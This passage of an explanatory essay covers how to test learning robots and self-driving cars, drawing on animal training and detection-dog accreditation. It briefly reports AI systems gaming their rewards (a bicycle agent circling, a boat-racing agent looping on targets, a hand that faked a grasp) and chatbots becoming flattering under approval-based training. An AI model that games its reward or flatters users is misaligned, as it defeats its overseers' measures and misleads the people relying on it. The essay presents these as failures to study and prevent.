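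These choices greatly affect the estimated crash rate for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the weighting and from Teoh and colleagues' use of the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90 percent in one and 76 percent in the other, so it seems well supported that their rate is lower, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

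Part of a large dataset can still be too small to support a conclusion. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag points out that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At that rate, Waymo had two crashes. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for two crashes over that distance is about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.5 for human drivers. The Austin result is therefore consistent with Waymo's cars being either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

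Critics also object to the comparison group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic braking works. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles partly answers this objection. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, nearly the same as its 92 percent advantage over all drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Teoh and colleagues add that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. A rate below the human average, which includes drunk drivers, does not by itself make a car safe.

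None of this can be extended to other companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, and a crash rate can't be calculated without it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can show that driverless cars have relatively few crashes of one kind, but not how often they crash.

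### What an update does to the record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. In the same mailing-list exchange, Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) lists this first among his objections to mileage arguments, because every update may invalidate earlier experience. Every change in the surroundings may also invalidate it.

Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in road safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. It evaluates new releases separately before they go on the road. This is reasonable, but the crash record then supports a claim about Waymo's development process over several years, not directly about the software running today.

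Each version provides little evidence about its own safety. Suppose a version runs for 4 million miles before the next replaces it. If it were as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause 0.84 serious crashes on average and have a 43 percent chance of causing none. Engineers could replace an excellent version with one twenty times worse and see nothing unusual before the next update.

### Fifty updates and one test

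Testing each update before release is not enough when there are many updates, because an unacceptable version can pass by chance. Suppose the university will accept a courtyard robot that falls on fewer than 1 percent of crossings, so each new version must make 300 crossings without a fall. A version that falls exactly 1 percent of the time passes about 5 percent of the time. If the developers submit 50 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

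Most updates are presumably better than that. If only 5 of the 50 are substandard, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent. But a team that keeps adjusting and resubmitting a failed version until one passes is in the worse position without noticing.

A stricter test would require about 690 clean crossings from each version, to keep the chance of any bad version passing at 5 percent across all 50. It would take longer and also reject more good versions. A good version that falls once in 1,000 crossings would pass the 300-crossing test 74 percent of the time, but the stricter one only half the time. For robots whose policy updates as they work, such as Wang and colleagues', running a test of this kind at every update is not feasible.

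### Ways of testing without starting again

Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by running every version through the same fixed set of situations, known as regression tests. The comparison is more precise because both versions face the same wet stone and the same bench. The tests can also catch catastrophic forgetting if the set includes the old skill. The method assumes that the set still resembles real use and that the developers haven't tuned the policy to it. As with *ENPIRE*'s coding agents, keeping whatever scores best for 50 rounds will probably tune the policy to the set even if nobody intends it, so each round needs some fresh situations.

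In shadow mode, the old version drives while the new one receives the same live camera images, and a computer records what the new one would have done. The new version puts nobody at risk, and the test covers ordinary days that no one would think to stage. But it can test only the moment the two versions first disagree. If the new version would have turned left round a group of students and the old one stopped, the next images show the view from where the robot stopped, so we can't tell whether the students would have stepped aside. Shadow mode is therefore better suited to testing systems that recognise things than systems that negotiate their way through people.

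In a staged release, the new version goes first to a few robots and then to more if nothing goes wrong. If a fleet has 100 robots that each make 1,000 crossings a week, and a new version seriously injures someone once in 10,000 crossings on average, releasing it to the whole fleet would injure about ten people in the first week. Running it on one robot for a week would most likely injure no one. Running it on ten robots the following week would have a 63 percent chance of injuring someone, and the operator could then withdraw it.

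A first stage without an injury proves less than it appears to. After those 11,000 crossings, the rule of three still allows a rate of 3 in 11,000, which would be 27 injuries a week across the whole fleet. The method works by limiting the damage, and it must keep doing so after the last stage. It assumes that the operator can restore the old version quickly, that faults appear early, and that the first sites resemble the rest. A careful operator will be tempted to start at the easiest site, which would undermine the last assumption. The version also has to stay fixed during each stage, so a robot that learns on its own at each site never completes a stage.

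Sequential testing saves trials by letting engineers check the results as they arrive and stop early. With an ordinary test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first good result would pass too many bad policies. A sequential test sets its thresholds to allow for repeated checks. For example, to decide whether a policy fails 1 percent or 10 percent of the time, the test starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The engineers accept the policy if the score reaches 20 and reject it if the score falls to 1/20. However often they check, a policy that fails 10 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. They accept the policy if the first 32 trials all succeed, and two early failures are enough to reject it.

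*Physical AI* reports that such tests can reduce the number of trials by up to 32 percent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them from pass-or-fail results to graded scores, which carry more information, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which 18 graded trials replaced 80 pass-or-fail trials. Using graded scores assumes that they measure what matters. Half a point for nearly finishing making tea reflects skill but may not account for spills. The trials must also be independent, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns, and the policy must not change during the test.

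Finally, engineers can keep part of the evidence from the previous version. If that version made 3,000 clean crossings and engineers count each as a tenth of a crossing, the old crossings count as 300. Adding 300 new ones brings the total to 600 and lowers the upper limit from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Insurers use a similar method called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to driverless cars whose operating area changes.

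The result then depends on how much the earlier trials are discounted, and no formula supplies that number. Gazi and colleagues, who describe the life of a learning system as repeated rounds of deployment, analysis and redeployment, caution that even extensive earlier data may not match the people a system encounters next. A single discount can also be too large for some trials and too small for others. If an update improved the robot's handling of crowds but erased what it had learned about rain, the old crossings in dry weather should count almost fully and those in wet weather not at all. Replaying recorded situations to both versions helps to show where their actions differ. If they agree in 99 percent of cases, new trials should go to the other 1 percent.

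### Situations outside the sample

Ten thousand crossings in dry conditions put no upper limit on the rate of falls on ice. Waymo's published comparison of its cars with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow. A problem can also exist when the crash count is zero. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction.

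Counting trials can at least estimate how often new kinds of event will occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on wartime work by his colleague Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a kind not seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 crossings included 12 kinds of event that happened only once, such as a wedding party or a burst pipe, the next crossing has about a 1.2 percent chance of bringing something new. The estimate assumes that the courtyard isn't changing, and it doesn't predict what the robot will do.

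### Systems that change their own test

A robot can also improve its record by driving away people who dislike it. Suppose it falls or bumps into something on 0.1 percent of crossings when the courtyard is empty and 5 percent when it is crowded. At first, 200 of its 1,000 weekly crossings are crowded, so it fails about 11 times a week. Once people avoid the courtyard and only 20 crossings a week are crowded, it fails about twice a week, though its policy has not changed and is just as dangerous to anyone who comes back.

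Counting trials separately for each condition and reporting how often each condition occurs would expose this change. A change is harder to detect when the system influences a condition nobody recorded. In Lyft's switchback experiment, drivers soon spread out again. But people who have stopped using a courtyard may not come back when the robot is switched off for a week, and the count omits the crossings they no longer make.

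## Animal training methods used on machines

Animal trainers have to produce a behaviour as well as measure it, in learners whose brains they can't read. Researchers have borrowed several of their methods for machines. The central one is shaping, which means rewarding successive steps towards the wanted behaviour. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed it with pigeons and rats in the 1930s and 1940s.

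### The trainer's procedure

1. Reward small steps. To teach a dog to fetch slippers, in an example from Brown University (2024), the trainer rewards it for going into the closet, then only for going in and picking up the slippers, and finally only for bringing them. An earlier step stops earning a reward once the dog can do the next one.
2. Time the reward exactly. In Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), pigeons got food at fixed intervals whatever they did, and still developed odd routines, such as hopping from the right foot to the left. The food had strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing. Since a treat takes a few seconds to deliver, trainers first pair a click with food until the click works as a reward, then click at the moment the animal does the right thing.
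3. Thin out the rewards. Once the behaviour is steady, the trainer rewards it only now and then, at unpredictable moments. An animal used to this keeps working through long stretches without food.
4. Repeat the behaviour in new places, with distractions, until it holds. Otherwise the animal may have learned a cue that the trainer never noticed. A former trainer writing in Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence* describes a dog that always hears the oven buzzer along with the word "sit", and so learns to sit for the buzzer too.

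Moving the coin in CoinRun is a drill of the last kind.

### Pigeons in a missile

Skinner's most demanding test of the procedure was a wartime plan to have pigeons steer a missile, which he describes in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960). The missile, the Pelican, was a gliding bomb that still lacked a working guidance system. A lens in its nose would project the scene ahead onto a plate in front of a harnessed pigeon trained to peck at the target. Pecks at the centre kept the missile on course, and pecks to one side let more air through the valves on that side, which corrected the steering.

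The team rewarded pecks with grain on an irregular schedule, until a bird would track a target for minutes without grain. They taught the birds to ignore patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and got them used to pistol shots, vibration and changes in air pressure. They also tested whether a bird that knew one figure would respond to it upside down, in another size or colour, or against another background. During training, the target area moved slowly past each bird so that it practised on every part. The team recorded which part each reward was for, to find the parts with too little practice, and few robot datasets include a similar record.

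In a demonstration, one pigeon held the simulated missile on a street crossing in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although a pause in pecking of a second or two would have lost the target. The pigeons never steered a real missile. An engineer calculated from the team's data that the missile would swing wildly and lose its target, but the simulator tracked well with three birds in control. At the final hearing, a committee member blocked the projector's beam, and the pigeon stopped pecking at once and resumed within a fraction of a second when the image returned. The committee still turned the project down in 1944. Skinner thought the sight of a live bird had reminded them how far-fetched the idea was.

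This is Skinner's own account, but the Naval Research Laboratory later continued the work and found that a single pigeon tracked surprisingly well, though it occasionally lost the target. Skinner kept 30 of the birds, and after six years without practice they struck the right target immediately.

### Robot shaping and the robot dog

In the 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, in Milan, used shaping on real robots, which they called robot shaping. One of their robots, a small wheeled one called AutonoMouse, learned to follow a light. The experimenters wrote a training program that rewarded the robot immediately after each move that fit their idea of the right behaviour. For example, the program could reward any move that brought the robot closer to the light. The robot doesn't have to wait until the end of a task for a reward, but someone has to be able to measure its progress at every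 step.

A few years later, Kaplan, Oudeyer, Kubinyi and Miklósi tried clicker training on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Another group used it on a simulated dog, which learned sequences of actions and linked them to spoken commands. Knox and Stone point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that neither group measured performance on a defined scale, so these experiments show that the method can work on a machine but not how well.

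### TAMER: predicting approval

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, is for people who can judge a behaviour but can't program it. The trainer watches and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict these signals and takes the action for which it predicts the most approval.

The prediction is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation and the action. After each key press, the program adjusts the weights:

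error = approval received − approval predicted

new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature

If the trainer presses no button, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the lack of a press as a reward of zero.

TAMER also ignores future rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so the program can treat the approval as a judgment of the move itself.

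People react late, so TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over recent actions. In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the key press, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

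Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines a game, while the four other methods in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared five at most. The best of those four eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also mention a fifth program, which reached about 42 lines by its third game but had lost the skill by the fifth. In the car task, nineteen trainers got better results than a standard learning method for the first five attempts and about the same after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. So human approval helped the programs learn quickly at first, but it couldn't take them much beyond what the trainers could judge.

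### COACH: approval as advantage

TAMER treats approval as a fixed score for each action, but a good trainer's standards rise as the animal improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary people also raise their standards. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area, and rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script in which its behaviour was bad, mediocre or good for the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route.

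People rewarded or punished the first step of that route depending on how the dog had behaved before. Those who had seen a bad dog gave it 9.8 points on average, those who had seen a mediocre dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this as an advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner currently does

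RECAP labels its robots' actions with the same quantity, the advantage, but a neural network estimates it instead of a person. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 3 and should be praised. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −4. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes a habit, so the trainer can gradually stop rewarding it. The formula therefore reproduces two animal training practices, rewarding small steps toward the goal and phasing out rewards for learned behavior.

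Their method, COACH, uses the trainer's signal f directly to change the policy:

change in weights = α × f × (direction that makes the recent action more likely)

Here α sets the size of each change. Suppose a robot turns left and right equally often. With a simple policy and α at 0.4, a signal of +1 after a left turn raises the chance of turning left to 60 percent. A signal of +4 raises it to 83 percent, and −1 lowers it to 40 percent.

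MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of them trained it with a game controller, and it learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time for checking them. The trainer taught one behaviour by luring. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball, then the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave feedback of +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This worked because a +4 gave credit to much earlier actions than a +1 did. Going back in time, the credit halved about every four minutes for a +4 and about every half-second for a +1.

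TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined several. It also forgot behaviours it had learned. Suppose many quick rewards have trained it to predict 10 points for staying still, and it predicts 6 for driving forward. If the robot stays still and the trainer gives it a single point, the prediction was 9 points too high. With a step size of 0.5, it falls to 5.5, below the prediction for driving forward, so the reward makes the robot drive off. In COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour.

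The evidence for the advantage model is weaker than the evidence that people's standards move. When a dog repeats its usual mediocre step, the advantage is zero, yet people scolded that dog hardest. They were probably comparing the step with the best route as well as with the dog's own habits. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* gives a proof that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy, but the proof assumes that feedback equals the advantage exactly. The feedback delay is also hard to set. The TurtleBot's trainer needed a setting of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over a second worked for other trainers and another task.

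### How extra reward can change the goal

A trainer who sees a dog running in and out of a closet for treats stops giving them, but a reward formula written in advance keeps rewarding the same behavior.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. They later got it to reach a goal 1,000 metres away, using one network for balancing and another for steering. Nearly two decades later, a program in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small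 amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't cause this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. For moving from s to s', the learner gets, on top of the normal reward,

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

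Suppose the courtyard robot has three states: the gate, the fountain and the door. It can move from the gate to the fountain, and from the fountain to the door or back to the gate. Reaching the door earns 10 points and ends the crossing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The careless designer adds 3 points for every move towards the door. The careful designer sets the potential to 5 at the fountain and 0 at the gate and the door.

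| | Original reward | With careless bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to fountain | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Fountain to door | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Fountain to gate | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total for going straight to the door | 9 | 14.7 | 9 |
| Total for circling forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the careless bonus, a robot that learns the best policy for its reward circles between the gate and the fountain and never delivers anything. With the potential, the robot gains 4.5 points for reaching the fountain and loses 5 for leaving it one step later. The discount factor of 0.9 reduces that loss to 4.5, so the two cancel.

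This cancelling happens on every route. Over a whole crossing, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't change where it started, so the extra reward can't affect which route is best. The final state must have a potential of 0, or the total extra reward would depend on when the robot arrived. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of addition apart from rescaling the rewards can change the best policy in some task.

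The closer the potential is to the true value of each state, the more it helps. In the example, the true values are 9 at the gate and 10 at the fountain. With those as potentials, the robot gets 0 for each correct move and −1.9 for turning back at the fountain, so it can choose correctly by looking one step ahead, as TAMER does. In this case the shaped reward equals the advantage, measured against the best policy instead of the learner's current one. According to Klassen (2016), a rough estimate of the distance to the goal served as the potential in a grid world in the original tests. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner gets the same benefit from using the potential as its starting estimates. A poor potential therefore has the same effect as poor starting estimates, which the learner can correct with experience.

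The guarantee covers only the original reward. If the designer sets the penalty for a fall too low, a potential will help the robot learn the dangerous route sooner.

### Trainers' methods since 2025

Developers now use TAMER's idea on a very large scale by training chatbots on predicted human preferences, as researchers did with the simulated hand that faked its grasp. One known side effect is flattery, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies repeated human feedback and language models to robot gestures.

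Other researchers want to reward small steps without a human trainer. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a learner that works out its own step-by-step rewards from a signal that indicates only whether an attempt succeeded. In other recent work, models trained on internet images and text judge each step. Using these models costs much less than employing a trainer, but a model that misjudges a half-folded shirt will make the same mistake every time.

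Trainers also make a task easier at first and then remove the help. Engineers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems did this in 2018 with temporary "training wheels" on a real hopping robot. In a March 2026 design study, *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, designers and architects discussed robotic walls that move around the people in a room. They wanted a new wall to start with few abilities and learn its users' preferences gradually, which one account compared to training a pet. These were opinions about a machine that didn't yet learn this way. The study also warns that trust drops sharply when robots forget.

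### Sliding back to instinct

Keller and Marian Breland worked with Skinner on the pigeons and then set up a business that trained animals for shows, advertisements and shop displays. They trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of failures that their theory of learning could not explain.

One raccoon had to drop coins into a box for food. It managed one coin with some reluctance, but with two it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box, as raccoons do with crayfish. The habit got worse even though it delayed the food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, briskly at first. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air, and making the pigs hungrier didn't help. One eventually took about ten minutes to move four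 coins six feet and didn't earn enough food for the day.

Some failures appeared only when the situation changed. Chickens learned to peck stationary plastic capsules off a slide, but when the capsules rolled down, at least a fifth of the birds grabbed them and pounded them on the floor. Other chickens played a miniature baseball game reliably from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field.

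The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because learned behaviour gave way to the animal's natural ways of getting food. They concluded that trainers had wrongly assumed that animals arrive as blank slates, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response is about equally easy to attach to any signal. Their evidence is a set of case reports with few counts, which they picked "more or less at random". But the pigs' decline happened repeatedly, and a test in the first week would have missed it.

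Although robots have no instincts, pretrained models have habits. For example, π0.5 kept reaching for the old object when the instruction named a new one. The pigs' failure was different, because they had learned the right behaviour and lost it while it was still earning food. Continued training with an accurate reward should bring a robot back to the rewarded behaviour, but a faulty reward doesn't provide this protection.

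### Where the comparison breaks

An animal trainer has to work with the drives the animal already has. Skinner's team studied how hungry a pigeon should be, and noted that pigeons were said to find hemp seed especially delicious. A robot's designer chooses what counts as a reward, so the robot has no instincts that interfere with its training, but it also has none that protect it. A dog avoids fire and long drops without any training, while a robot avoids them only if its reward penalizes them or its earlier training covered them. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an artificial arm could have a drive of its own, such as keeping its motors from overheating, alongside the goal of winning its user's approval. Approval could then teach it to put the user's goals first.

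An animal is also born with a working body and senses, so a few dozen rewards can be enough to train it. The Google robots that learned to grasp started with almost no abilities and needed 580,000 attempts. The TurtleBot's two-minute lessons look closer to an animal's, but MacGlashan and colleagues had hand-built its vision to pick out the pink ball and the cylinder. In newer robots, pretraining supplies part of what an animal inherits, so a few hundred attempts can make a large difference.

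Simulated training also runs too fast for a person to reward each attempt. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a robot can make millions of attempts in a simulator, so a formula or network has to capture their judgement and give the rewards. If the predicted approval has a flaw, the robot can practise exploiting it thousands of times before anyone watches a clip, whereas a dog can fool its trainer only as fast as the trainer hands out treats.

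Finally, a trainer has to teach every animal separately, while a company can copy a policy to a thousand robots in minutes, but the copies share every fault. Skinner planned to put three pigeons in each missile and follow the majority, to guard against a lapse by any one bird. If each bird loses the target 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two lose it at once only about 0.7 percent of the time. Three copies of one frozen policy with the same 5 percent failure rate, given the same image, would all fail at once, so the majority would still lose the target 5 percent of the time.

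## How trained animals are tested and trusted, and what carries over to machines

The committee that reviewed Skinner's project turned down pigeons that had tracked targets well in a simulator. Other trained animals have earned more trust, and people now farm land because rats and dogs have searched it for mines. Nobody can check what an animal has learned by looking at its brain, so this trust has to rest on tests and on rules for working with the animal afterwards. Early results were poor. At a US Army demonstration at Fort Belvoir in 1943, mine dogs missed 20 percent of the targets and gave false alarms another 20 percent of the time.

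### What the animals have to pass

The charity APOPO trains African giant pouched rats to scratch at the ground above buried explosives. Before a rat goes to a minefield, it must search 400 square metres in which only the head supervisor knows where the mines are. APOPO's *24 New Mine Detection Rats Arrive in Cambodia* describes a stricter version that allows no false alarms. National authorities also test the animals, and APOPO describes the rules for its dogs' test in Cambodia in April 2025. For explosives dogs, the UK government's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme Private Industry* sets a test for private security firms, and Standard 092, from 2022, serves a similar purpose in the United States.

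| Animal | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| APOPO mine rat | 400 square metres of ground | Finds every mine, with at most one false indication |
| Mine dog in Cambodia | Four boxes, each 10 metres square | Indicates within 1.25 metres of a target, with at most one false indication per box |
| UK explosives dog | A line-up of scents, then four searches | At most two false alarms in the searches |
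| US explosives dog | Line-ups, and searches of rooms, parcels, vehicles and luggage | 90 percent correct alerts and under 10 percent false alerts |

In the mine tests, a rat may pass with one false alarm, but not if it misses a mine. A missed mine can kill, while a false alarm only means some careful digging for a deminer.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. If the plot holds ten mines, a rat that misses one mine in ten will find them all about 35 percent of the time. APOPO (2025) reports that 20 of 24 rats passed Cambodia's external test and that it had set the other four aside for visitor demonstrations, so every rat tested seems to have passed. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether APOPO trains its rats very well or the test is easy. The field results are more reassuring. In 2009, APOPO's rats searched 93,400 square metres and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices,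 and people with metal detectors found no more mines.

A second animal can catch the first one's mistakes only if the two have different weaknesses. The UK government advises against sending a second dog to confirm an alert, because a harmless substance that smells like an explosive could attract both. Copies of one robot policy are even more likely to share mistakes, because they are identical.

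The UK test is designed to make it hard for a dog to cheat. The handler isn't told how many hides there are, or of what kind. Because a dog might notice which objects someone has moved recently, in every search the assessor touches or disturbs at least six things without hiding anything there, and sets out at least two distracting items or smells. At least three of the search areas must be in regular use. Dog and handler pass or fail together, and if the dog shows interest in a real hide but the handler overlooks it, the assessor records a miss.

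Working dogs don't necessarily meet such standards. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 American dog-and-handler teams, all with dogs already in service, on the Standard 092 searches and on more realistic ones, such as finding less than a gram of residue in a pressure cooker inside someone's luggage. No team would have passed Standard 092. Performance on the two kinds of search was similar, so Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the standard may predict how well a team does at work. But because no team reached the pass mark, they couldn't check whether teams that pass do better than teams that fail.

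Guide dog schools commonly test a dog by having a blindfolded instructor follow it through real streets while a colleague watches, and the result is an expert's judgement rather than a count. Assistance Dogs International, which accredits schools, says service dogs, which help people with other disabilities, should respond to 90 percent of commands at the first request. That figure would be a poor measure of a guide dog's safety, since a guide dog sometimes has to disobey.

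### Clever Hans

The rule that handlers mustn't know the answers comes largely from the case of Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher. Hans answered questions, including sums, by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was right around nine times in ten or better when the questioner knew it, and less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. Hans also did badly when Pfungst kept him from seeing the questioner.

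Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then took the horse's part, tapping out answers to questions that people held in their minds, and nearly all of them gave him the same signal without realising it. He found the signal hard to suppress in himself even after he knew about it.

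The commission looked for cheating and found none because nobody was cheating. Even honest people can give away an answer they know, so the remedy is to keep it from them. In a single-blind test, the handler doesn't know where the targets are, and in a double-blind test, nobody present does. APOPO withholds the answers from its rats' trainers for this reason, according to Scientific American's *Giant African Rats Detect Land Mines and TB for a Living*. The UK accreditation test seems to be only single-blind, since the assessor who sets out the search also scores it. However, NPSA, the UK's protective security authority, publishes a guidance note on why handlers should train and test dogs double-blind.

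### Dogs that alerted where handlers expected a scent

Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested the same effect on working detection dogs in *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011). Eighteen teams, trained to find drugs, explosives or both, each searched four rooms twice. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but the handlers were told that in two of them a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. One room had only the paper, one had only hidden food and toys to attract the dog, one had both in the same place, and one had neither.

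Every alert was therefore wrong, and the handlers reported 225 of them. Only 21 of the 144 searches ended without one. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, so the paper changed where alerts happened without producing more of them overall. In the marked rooms, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location more than the food and toys did.

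There are good criticisms of this study. It used no real targets, so it measured false alerts but couldn't show how many targets the teams would have found. An experimenter had also told the handlers that there was something to find, which doesn't usually happen at work. The rooms may have held stray odours, though it's hard to see why these would collect at a piece of paper. And because the handlers called the alerts, the experiment can't show whether a dog reacted to its handler or the handler misread the dog. That distinction matters less to anyone who relies on the team because, as Karpinsky and colleagues point out, the handler's call decides what happens next.

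I expect the same thing in robot trials, where people place the objects, reset the scene and decide whether the attempt counts as a success. An operator who hopes the new policy is better may set the box down a little straighter, or count a doubtful fold as a success. The precaution is easy to apply here, because a computer can choose at random which version runs next and keep the choice hidden until all the labels are in.

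Blank searches, in which there is nothing to find, also carry over to machines. The UK scheme requires them in training because nearly all real searches are blank. The equivalent for a robot is an instruction it can't carry out, such as fetching a bottle that isn't there. The robot should stop and report the problem, but one frozen model in the earlier tests reached for the bottle's usual place.

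### Certificates against field records

In 2006 a Florida police officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Wheetley's dog Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest in the truck.

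Florida's supreme court wanted the state to produce the field record of Aldo, a police drug dog, including the alerts that had led to nothing. His handler, Officer Wheetley, had recorded only the alerts that ended in arrests. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the demand. Justice Elena Kagan argued that field records are a poor measure of a dog's reliability. If the dog misses drugs, the police usually don't search, so nobody finds out. If it alerts and the police find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were in the car earlier. Controlled tests don't have these problems, because the tester knows where the drugs are. The Court held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog in a controlled setting, a court can presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless other evidence conflicts. A defendant can still argue that the test was too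 lax or its methods faulty.

Field records can also mislead because they depend on how common the target is. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 percent of cars with drugs in them and to 10 percent of cars without. If half the cars in a test contain drugs, 90 percent of its alerts will be right. If one car in 20 on the road contains drugs, then out of 1,000 cars the dog will alert to 45 of the 50 with drugs and 95 of the 950 without. Only 32 percent of its alerts will be right, although the dog is as good at detecting drugs as before.

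The calculation also counts against the Court's conclusion. A person deciding whether to believe an alert on the road needs the 32 percent figure, which a certificate doesn't provide. A certificate also guarantees little unless the test was strict, as the 56 working teams that fell short of Standard 092 suggest. Wheetley's records were bad mostly because of what he chose to leave out, which is a reason to keep better records.

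The Court was also ruling only on searches, which require just a fair probability of finding evidence. We would set a much higher bar for a machine that could injure someone. Other bodies limit what an alert can justify. Although the North American Police Work Dog Association notes that courts usually accept its certification as testimony, a draft standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) warns that a dog team's result alone isn't enough to charge someone. The UK government's *Explosives detection dog standard search module* recommends using dogs only alongside other measures.

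Field records should count for more with robots than with dogs. A robot can save everything its cameras saw, so engineers can search the footage for what it missed, whereas nobody can replay what a dog smelled. Controlled tests are still needed for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Neither kind of evidence would reveal every failure, and the Florida case shows how easily an organisation ends up keeping only the favourable results.

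### Probe tests

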